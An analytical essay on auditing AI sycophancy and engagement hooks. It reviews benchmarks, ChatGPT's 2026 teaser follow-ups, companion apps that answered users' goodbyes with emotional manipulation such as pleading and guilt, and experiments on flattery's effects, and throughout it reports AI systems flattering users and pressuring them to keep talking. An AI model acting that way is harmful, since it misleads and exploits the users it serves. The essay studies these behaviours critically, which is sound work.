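Small changes in wording can greatly change a test's results. In SycEval, a widely used test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. But in its milder versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14 to 50 percentage points. Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

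Even the placement of an instruction about answer format affected the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. An audit of ideas would mix up the effects of ownership and confidence if its script said "my plan will work" for the user's own idea and "here is a plan" for a stranger's.

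Replies also vary from one run to the next. A model that gives in one time in five will probably not do so in any single run, so a tester who records only its most likely reply will miss the problem. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies to each question.

Testers usually need a second AI model to score thousands of replies, and that judge may be biased. Its own training may lead it to favor encouraging replies, or it may rate long replies as thorough when they are not. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies and compared their labels with the judge's. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the majority label was 0.70, while agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.63.

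Random mistakes by the judge shrink a real gap. If it mislabels one reply in ten in each direction, true rates of 60 and 35 per cent will appear as 58 and 38, which reduces the gap from 25 points to 20. A judge that favours a warm tone is a bigger problem, because it can create a gap where the advice is equally good. Asking whether the reply mentions a particular objection leaves less room for this bias than asking whether the reply is honest.

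Scripts can be too neat, because real users leave out important facts, change the subject and get upset. Lu's testers had prepared answers about the patient's history and gave them only when the doctor asked. A program playing the user can be given facts about savings, customers and costs and share them only when asked, which also shows whether the assistant asks. Using phrases from real conversations, with the users' permission, would make the script more natural.

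A model that detects a test may be more careful than it is with real users. The dentists in Zurich did not know that anyone was recording their advice, but a model may well detect a test when a new user presents a complete business plan and a fixed set of objections. The tester can check for this by comparing the model's replies to scripted users with its replies to real users who have similar ideas. If the model is much harsher on the scripted users, the audit probably understates the problem.

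The experts may also wrongly dismiss an unusual idea because it reminds them of past failures, and the audit would then penalise an assistant that had correctly judged it promising. A tester can set aside ideas on which the experts disagree, and can test the experts' forecasts on old projects with known results. If they give each project in a large group a one in ten chance of success, about a tenth should have succeeded. The plans with an added flaw are useful here because it is clear without a forecast that selling below cost will fail.

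### What existing benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, cover parts of this protocol. ELEPHANT uses requests for advice and posts from people asking whether they behaved badly. An AI judge records whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise. SYCON Bench applies pressure over several turns and, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position. Other benchmarks test for attempts to extend a chat.

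Yang and colleagues tested their three small models with ELEPHANT, SycEval and an older test of agreement with users' opinions. The finished models scored as follows, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer (SycEval) | 42.6% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism (ELEPHANT) | 74.5% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

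A claim that a model is "43 per cent sycophantic" or "92 per cent sycophantic" therefore means little without the name of the test, since both figures describe SmolLM3. These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are far smaller than leading commercial assistants, so their scores are a poor guide to what most users get. SycEval's original tests found sycophancy rates of 57 to 62 per cent in commercial models on mathematics problems, but those tests had the wording flaw that Gupta and colleagues identified. A high ELEPHANT score also does not always indicate bad advice, because an informed user who has just lost a job may want some sympathy before a list of objections.

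None of these tests requires a model to judge whether a plan is worth its remaining cost. *BrokenMath* comes closest in one respect, because every false theorem has a definite right answer. The best reply disproves the false statement and recovers the true one, and the worst gives a convincing proof of the false one. Models accepted false theorems more often when they also struggled to prove the original, true versions. An assistant may similarly endorse a bad business plan because it can't find the flaw. Presenting the plan as a stranger's helps distinguish this from flattery, since an assistant that can't find the flaw should miss it whoever owns the plan.

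## Whether assistants prolong conversations

A user may have wanted everything in a long chat, so length alone doesn't show that the assistant prolonged it. A better measure is the number of messages users send after getting what they came for, excluding any that an informed user would have sent anyway.

In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer asked ChatGPT about heart valve replacement and got a full answer, followed by a list of other things it could explain. These included survival rates and which famous people had had the operation ("quite a few", ChatGPT added). The writer had already learned enough and was ready to stop, but got curious and read about celebrities for half an hour. The same list might have helped a patient waiting for the operation, who could have good reason to ask about survival rates.

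### Marking the point where the need is met

A tester with a set of conversations could work as follows.

1. Have two raters read each conversation without knowing which version of the assistant produced it, and write down in a sentence what the user wanted.
2. Have each rater mark the first reply that gave the user all of it.
3. Have them also mark the first reply that could have done so, given what the user had said by then.
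4. Sort the user's later messages by what prompted them.

| What the user does next | Does the message count as prolonging? |
|---|---|
| Raises a new subject unprompted | No |
| Reports that the answer did not work | No, and the raters should move the mark to a later reply |
| Accepts an offer that was worth the time it took | No |
| Accepts an offer that was not worth the time | Yes |
| Repeats a goodbye, or politely turns down an offer | Yes |

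Clarifying questions normally come before the user's need is met. An assistant can't list the documents for a visa without knowing the applicant's nationality, so asking about it is part of meeting the need. A useful next step comes after the need is met, but it doesn't count as prolonging the conversation, because an informed user would want to follow it up. For example, if someone asks how to register a company and the assistant mentions a tax deadline in three weeks, an informed user would want to ask about the deadline. Raters can apply this test by reading the reply to the extra message and judging whether that reply was worth the user's time.

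The third step detects answers that the assistant has split across messages. If the assistant holds back something the user needed, the user has to send another message to get it. With the second step alone, that message would look necessary because the user's need was not yet met. The gap between the two marks shows how many messages the user sent to get an answer that the assistant could have given at once.

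Goodbyes are easier to detect than whether a user's need was met, because a program can search for them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chats for 60 farewell expressions. These appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in the other two sets, which involved companion chatbots. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A test that relies on goodbyes will therefore miss most conversations and over-represent the most involved users.

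Even a careful count needs a comparison group, since assistants may add offers mostly to conversations that would have continued anyway. A developer could create one by hiding the closing offer from a random half of users. Suppose 180 of 1,000 people who see the offer send a message that counts, compared with 50 of 1,000 people who don't see it. The offer has then prolonged about 13 of every 100 conversations. Outside researchers could run the same test by building their own chat window on top of a commercial model.

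### The teasers of March 2026

People have complained about ChatGPT's closing lines almost since its launch. In *Could you make ChatGPT stop asking the user to ask questions?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ytu8 (2023) objected that every response ended with this request. In March 2026, people complained about closing lines that read like clickbait.

On 3 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised smoother conversations with fewer needless refusals and caveats. One sample answer, about baseball, ends by offering to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, and adds that this is "actually an interesting signal" about the sport's future. The older GPT-5.2 Instant also ended its answer to the same question with an offer, so such offers did not begin with the new model.

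By 7 March, Reddit users were sharing examples. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces the end of a reply about wolf cuts, a shaggy layered haircut. The reply mentioned "one very specific mistake" stylists make that can ruin the cut, especially for the user's type of hair, without identifying it. Leaving out the mistake is worse than offering a list of celebrities. If the mistake was real, anyone asking about the haircut would probably have wanted to know it, so it belonged in the answer.

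The 16 March entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announces a change to GPT-5.3 Instant meant to improve the tone of its follow-ups and reduce "teaser-style phrasing". It gives examples such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reported the next day that the difference was already visible. The entry mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant, although TechRadar had also noticed this phrasing in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

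The note is good evidence that the model produced teasers, because it comes from the company that made the model. In it, OpenAI does not say how common they were, how far the update reduced them, whether they had made conversations longer or what had caused them. They may have arisen because people who compare replies during training prefer those that end with an offer, because OpenAI chose a version that brought users back, as it had with GPT-4o in 2025, or because an attempt to make conversations flow better went too far. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. If it did, that was not enough to prevent the teasers.

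ChatGPT had started showing ads in the United States about a month earlier, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. OpenAI cut back the teasers 13 days after releasing the model, which is consistent with either an accident or a deliberate choice that met a backlash.

Similar complaints followed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer. In *Serious Report* (chrisred44, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a high school teacher wrote that a large share of replies ended with two or three suggested next steps, despite repeated instructions to leave them out. Even a conversation about how to stop the suggestions ended with one. The teacher had the same problem with GPT-5.5, and another user described a similar one.

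The teacher quotes only plain suggestions, such as "you could continue with", so it is unclear whether the teasers had returned. Some of these suggestions appeared beneath summaries of ChatGPT's saved memories and may have come from the app's interface rather than the model's replies. The teacher also complained that replies had become shorter and more businesslike, which one would not expect from a model tuned only to keep people talking.

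None of these complaints measures how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose 100 million people each receive ten replies a day. If one reply in a thousand ends with a teaser, users see a million teasers a day, enough to fill a forum with screenshots. The forum might look much the same if the rate were one in three. When complaints decline, the teasers may have stopped or people may have got used to them. Measuring the rate requires a random sample of replies.

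### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner to talk to, responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two members of the team judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

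| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish, an app for mental well-being. With Flourish included, 374 of 1,200 replies, or 31 per cent, were manipulative. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, pressing the user with questions and pretending to hold the user back physically. Hints that the user would miss something, the tactic closest to ChatGPT's teasers, made up 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, or about 6 per cent of all replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

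The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, some of which may be possessive by design. Someone who picks a jealous vampire may enjoy being told they can't leave, and might choose the same character again even knowing it would say this. The audit therefore shows how often the apps produced such replies, but not how often users would have preferred not to get them.

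### Do people stay?

The same researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion-style chatbot built on GPT-4. They then saw an on-screen instruction to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the participant | Further time |
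|---|---|---|
| Wishes the participant a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the participant's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Says the participant is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the participant not to go | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's reported increase of "up to 14×" is the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. That ratio is large because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

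Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In 75 per cent, the participant again said that they wanted to go, and in 43 per cent they answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. A product team that counted only messages would record these as higher engagement.

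A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population, compared the "one more thing" reply with the neutral one after conversations of either 5 or 15 minutes. The "one more thing" reply kept people talking about equally well after both. Participants who received it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who received the neutral reply. But both groups gave about 57 when asked whether they had expected to enjoy continuing.

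Curiosity may explain less of the effect than the paper suggests. In the second experiment, the researchers estimated that the hint added 0.25 to 0.30 messages by making people curious. If the hint's total effect was similar to the 3.4 messages in the first experiment, measured curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of it. Some people may have replied only because a speaker who announces "one more thing" seems to be waiting for permission to say it.

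In the first experiment, people whom the manipulative replies had angered tended to send more messages and write more words, but not to stay longer, which suggests they sent quick retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. These findings about feelings are weaker evidence than the message counts, because the researchers could randomly assign which replies people received but not how they felt.

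In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the "one more thing" reply scored 43 and a neutral reply 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reply about grabbing the user's arm scored 74. Readers found the "one more thing" reply more manipulative than the neutral one, but were no more inclined to leave. A company that watches for cancellations and complaints would therefore get little warning about the tactic that prolonged conversations most.

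Participants in the chat experiments said goodbye because a timer had run out, not because they had finished what they wanted to do. They also knew they were in a paid study and had only one conversation. The experiments measure a delay of a minute or two and cannot show whether people who meet such replies every day end up using an app more.

### Companion apps and general assistants

De Freitas and colleagues left general assistants such as ChatGPT out of their audit because companion apps, unlike assistants, sell a continuing emotional relationship. The 37 per cent figure therefore does not apply to general assistants. Most people who have just had help with a spreadsheet close the window without saying goodbye, and an assistant that begged them to stay would seem broken. The "one more thing" reply could work more easily in general assistants, since it worked after five minutes with an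 unfamiliar chatbot and resembles the teaser about the haircut, but the experiments did not test it on people who had come with a task.

Some people also use general assistants as companions. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The study was also open to users of purpose-built apps, but all 18 used general assistants. Most had begun with tasks such as school assignments and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing.

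Vecchione and colleagues argue that constant availability, automatic validation and the lack of a natural stopping point deepened people's reliance on chatbots. That is plausible, but interviews cannot show that the same people would have used a differently designed assistant less. Many had turned to chatbots because they lacked other support. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, and another did not want to burden friends. Some might have chosen to use chatbots just as much even with full information, because their alternatives were so poor.

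### Very long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studied some of the heaviest users, 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some answered a public survey and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

The remaining logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82 because some were very long. An AI model labelled each message for features such as declarations of love or claims that the chatbot was conscious. In a sample that people also labelled, its labels matched the majority human label 78 per cent of the time.

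The researchers used a regression to predict how many more messages would follow each message, based on whether it had a given feature and on its relative position in the conversation. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a claim to be conscious, it appears to have been more than 50 per cent longer, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.

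Here too, causation may run the other way, since a user in love with a chatbot is likely to keep writing. Long conversations also leave more time for a declaration of love, and adjusting for relative position does not solve this problem if relative position means the fraction of the conversation that has passed. Suppose a declaration comes at message 100 of 200 in one conversation, and an ordinary message comes at message 50 of 100 in another. Both are halfway through, so the regression treats them as comparable and associates the declaration with twice as many remaining messages, 100 rather than 50. But the first conversation was already twice as long when the declaration came, and the declaration cannot have caused those earlier messages.

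On this reading, the result shows little more than that romantic messages occur in long conversations. The paper acknowledges that such topics might promote heavy use or result from it. A better analysis would compare messages that come after the same number of earlier messages, preferably from the same user. Even then, the user's mood could explain both the declaration and the conversation's length. Only an experiment that varies the chatbot's replies at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with farewells, can separate the effect of the replies from that of the user's mood. The logs are still useful for choosing which kinds of reply to test.

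### Benchmarks for engagement hooks

Several benchmarks test whether assistants try to extend a chat. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an engagement hook as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Avoiding these hooks is one of its nine requirements. Others cover flattery and failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI.

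The study tested 26 models on 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT chats. About a third of the messages were in the users' own words, and AI had rewritten the rest. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each reply broke the relevant requirements. The table lists some of the models and the share of all checks each one failed.

| Model | Checks failed, all nine requirements |
|---|---|
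| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |

The overall scores do not measure engagement hooks separately, so a model with a low score could still use more hooks than its rivals. Across all models, the rule against flattery was the third most often broken, in 54 per cent of checks. The rule against hooks was not among the top three, so its average should be no higher than that.

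The scores also don't show how often users encounter such behaviour. Huang and colleagues included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, which makes the test much harder than ordinary use. The test is better suited to comparing models, and the ranking hardly changed when models from other companies did the judging.

Another test used 229 conversations of two to five turns. Grok-4.7 again did best, failing 20.1 per cent of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 24.0 per cent. The models wrote new replies, but the user's messages came from old chats and were fixed, so a hook could not make the user stay or leave. The test therefore detects attempts to prolong a conversation but not whether they work.

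The "user retention" category in DarkBench (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks mainly for chatbots that try to befriend the user, so a reply could pass while still ending with a hook, such as a teaser, that invites another message. Huang and colleagues note that DarkBench relies largely on invented prompts, which may not reflect what real users write. A tester interested in conversation length should ask for the results on hooks or retention alone and read some of the replies behind them.

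### Attempts, effects and incentives

The strongest evidence that commercial products try to keep users from leaving comes from the five companion apps that answered goodbyes with manipulation. For general assistants, the best evidence is OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3 Instant. The evidence that such attempts succeed comes from Jessie, a chatbot built for an experiment. Neither the audit nor the release note measured whether real customers stayed longer, and the TechRadar writer who lost half an hour is a single case.

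The link to a commercial incentive is weaker still. Flourish, which never tried to keep the user in the conversation, is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, unlike the other five apps. That fits a commercial explanation, but Flourish also differs in its purpose and the kind of character it presents. Among the other five, the two apps with the most manipulative replies carried ads, but so did Chai, which had the fewest.

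De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or somewhere else, and whether the companies knew how common it was. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT's teasers. If they arose because human raters like replies that end with an offer, they could continue even after any engagement target was dropped.

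## Whether assistants keep people on weak ideas

A user who brings a weak idea to an assistant often hopes to hear that it is good. Two large experiments from 2026 tested how an assistant's agreement affects people's judgement, and their results seem to conflict. In one, flattering replies made people surer that they were right, while in the other, chatting with an assistant that favoured their side moved people away from their first inclination.

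### Approval for people who behaved badly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

Human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time on 3,027 requests for everyday advice, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. Models sided with the poster on 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also approved of 47 per cent of the harmful acts in a third set, such as lying about when a document was sent. The Decoder reproduces an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention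 to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is also 49, so this is probably a gap in percentage points. The figure for the Reddit posts can't be a ratio, because the researchers chose only posts where people had judged against the poster, making the human rate zero. If the everyday figure is also in points, models approved of about 87 per cent of everyday actions.

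Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of approval. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. For all three experiments, the table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on a scale of 1 to 7, when they got approval rather than disapproval.

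| | Read one reply (804 people) | Read one reply, said to be from a person or an AI (801) | Live chat about own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

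Participants who read a reply also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement about as much. So a label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably not protect someone with a weak business plan from being swayed by its approval.

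These gaps combine the effect of praise with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so disapproval was not necessarily the honest answer.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without an assistant. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that social scientists often study, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or what tax someone owes. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first chatted for up to four minutes with one of two versions of an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the ordinary version to resemble ChatGPT and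 instructed the extra-sycophantic version to help people feel confident in their leaning. Every participant made some decisions without an assistant and some with each version.

The ordinary assistant gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but users who leaned in opposite directions ended closer together after a chat. If they had taken the arguments at face value, they should have ended further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much choices typically vary). After a chat, those leaning towards a higher figure had come down by 0.11 and those leaning towards a lower one had gone up by 0.10. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

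The extra-sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments from 62 to 77 per cent, and nearly all of the narrowing between the groups disappeared. The remaining 0.03 standard deviations could easily be chance. Slanted advice therefore influenced people, but even the heavier slant did not leave the groups further apart than having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something useful from the ordinary assistant and allowed for its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, users' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery. But people chose how often to use AI, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

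Most specialists did not expect this result. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85 per cent correctly predicted that the assistant would favour the user's side. But 82 per cent expected it to drive people further apart, and only 10 per cent expected a narrowing at least as large as the one observed. (The narrowing was 0.13 in this comparison, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence instead of choice in the three yes-or-no decisions.) The survey had asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Still, evidence that an assistant flatters users does not show what they then decide.

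Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an unusually frank assistant could explain their results. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. All of these models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The assistant in the experiment was more sycophantic than 73.5 per cent of them, and none was as sycophantic as the extra-sycophantic version. Sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, and assistants may become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

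A smaller gap between users also does not mean that fewer of them pursue weak ideas. Suppose 100 founders with weak ideas lean towards continuing and another 100 lean towards stopping. Without an assistant, 90 of the first group and 20 of the second continue, or 110 in all. After a chat, 85 and 30 continue, or 115 in all. The gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 55, but five more people continue with weak ideas. In the experiment, the two groups moved by about the same amount. If most people who bring a project to an assistant already lean towards continuing, the same shifts would reduce the total number who continue. Nobody knows whether a result from a four-minute decision would hold for a project that someone has worked on for a year.

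### Why both results can be right

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A disapproving reply | No chat |
| Subject | The user's own behaviour in a dispute | 30 decisions, mostly about money |
| Outcome | Stated beliefs and intentions | A final choice, usually with money at stake |
| Amount of flattery | In the live chat, about as much as commercial models | About as much as commercial models, and a version with more |

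The measured effect of a flattering assistant probably depends most on what it is compared with. Suppose people rate their conviction that they are right at 5.0 out of 7 with no assistant, 4.8 after talking to a typical flattering assistant and 3.8 after talking to a critical one. Studies could correctly find either that the flattering assistant raises conviction by a full point compared with the critical one, or that it lowers conviction by 0.2 compared with no assistant.

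*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, made by having the model remove praise and agreement from its replies in a second pass. In a test with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured somewhat different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism produced part of the effect they found.

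The subject may matter too. Someone estimating a stranger's tax bill has nothing to defend, unlike someone who has quarrelled with a sister or, probably, a founder who has told friends and family about a new business. People may also say they are less willing to apologise and then apologise anyway, so the change in stated intentions can be larger than the change in behaviour.

The informed-user benchmark requires a comparison with honest advice, which neither experiment quite provides. In the Reddit disputes, where most people thought the user was wrong, the disapproving replies were closer to honest advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are also compatible with a loss relative to honest advice. Extra flattery removed most of the chat's benefit, so a franker assistant than the ordinary one might have helped more, but they did not test one.

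### Do users reward flattery?

A company gains from flattery only if it brings people back. Cheng and colleagues found that people who got approval were about 13 per cent more willing to return, and argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. But the comparison was with a chatbot that told users they had behaved badly, so their preference for approval is not surprising.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the one in three expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging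 chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for less sycophantic chatbots. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that their answer might count. About 65 per cent did. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which might be due to chance. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. These effects are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered much more than the extra sycophancy.

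All three results would make sense if people like a certain amount of agreement and today's assistants already supply it. A company would then lose some users by removing it and gain none by adding more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. The difference could also come from the subject of the conversation, since people discussing a personal problem may want sympathy more than people deciding how to invest $100 do. Users with a business plan may want both an accurate forecast and some encouragement, and it is not obvious which they would reward.

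Saying that one would return is also weaker evidence than returning. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update recorded real visits, but the update changed more than the flattery. Testers also need to know what the flattering version was compared with. "Users prefer sycophantic AI" could mean that they prefer it to criticism, to neutrality or to slightly less sycophancy, and only the last would give a company a reason to make its assistant more sycophantic.

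Flattery can also affect what users do after the chat. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. The differences were small, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively. They could still matter if a user with a weak idea doesn't discuss it with someone who has relevant experience, such as a friend who once ran a café.

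The longest experiment in the same paper lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either used no AI or had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Many of the topics involved a questionable action, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people with either of the others, though they felt no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. The experiment was closer to repeated use than a single chat is, but the topics changed between conversations and the chatbot didn't remember earlier ones, so it didn't test what happens when someone returns to the same idea, such as a founder who discusses one plan every evening.

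### How often Claude flatters people who want guidance

Experiments produce the flattery they study, so they can't show how often users encounter it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users, about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automatic check tested for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude would fail, for example, by telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

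Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the conversations and so about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 25 is 3 points out of 9). The average rate for topics other than relationships was about 7 per cent. Weak business ideas are most likely to come up in conversations about careers, which made up 26 per cent of the total, and money, which made up 11 per cent.

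The rate doubled from 9 to 18 per cent when users objected to what Claude had told them. This supports the advice to give a scripted user some polite objections, since someone attached to a plan is likely to defend it.

Anthropic used what it had learned to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave its models the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else had changed. The test may also favour newer models, because the conversations were chosen from older models' failures.

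The figures come from a company studying its own product, with another Claude model as the judge. Staff checked only a small number of the grades by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share. A judge trained by the same company may miss the same faults as the model it grades. Even an impartial judge could grade only on the basis of what the user had written. If a founder leaves out the rent, the conversation won't show that the plan loses money, and praise for it may look proportionate.

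Anthropic also notes that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, so on the tester's checklist this is evidence only about the replies. At a rate of 7 per cent, those replies could do a great deal of harm if they reach people about to spend their savings, or very little if people ignore them.

### How an assistant can support a false theory

Some people hold on to a false discovery for weeks with a chatbot's encouragement. Logs of delusional conversations contain this encouragement, but readers cannot tell from them how much of a user's conviction came from the chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines one way a chatbot might sustain a false belief in a much simpler setting, a puzzle based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960.

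In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is "any numbers in rising order". A sycophantic assistant could offer 8, 10, 12 as another example. It fits the rule, so the assistant has said nothing false, but it also fits the wrong guess and seems to confirm it. The sequence 1, 2, 10 would have shown the user that the guess was too narrow.

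In the experiment, 105 people worked with an ordinary GPT model, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. The change had a standard deviation of 22.7 points, so many probably became less confident. Other participants saw random examples of the true rule, which exposed them to numbers they would not have expected from their guesses.

The puzzle is very different from months of work on a theory of physics, but the mechanism applies directly to weak ideas. An assistant can name five real subscription businesses that succeeded and leave out the fifty that closed. A tester who checks only whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong, which is why the audit includes a score for omitted objections.

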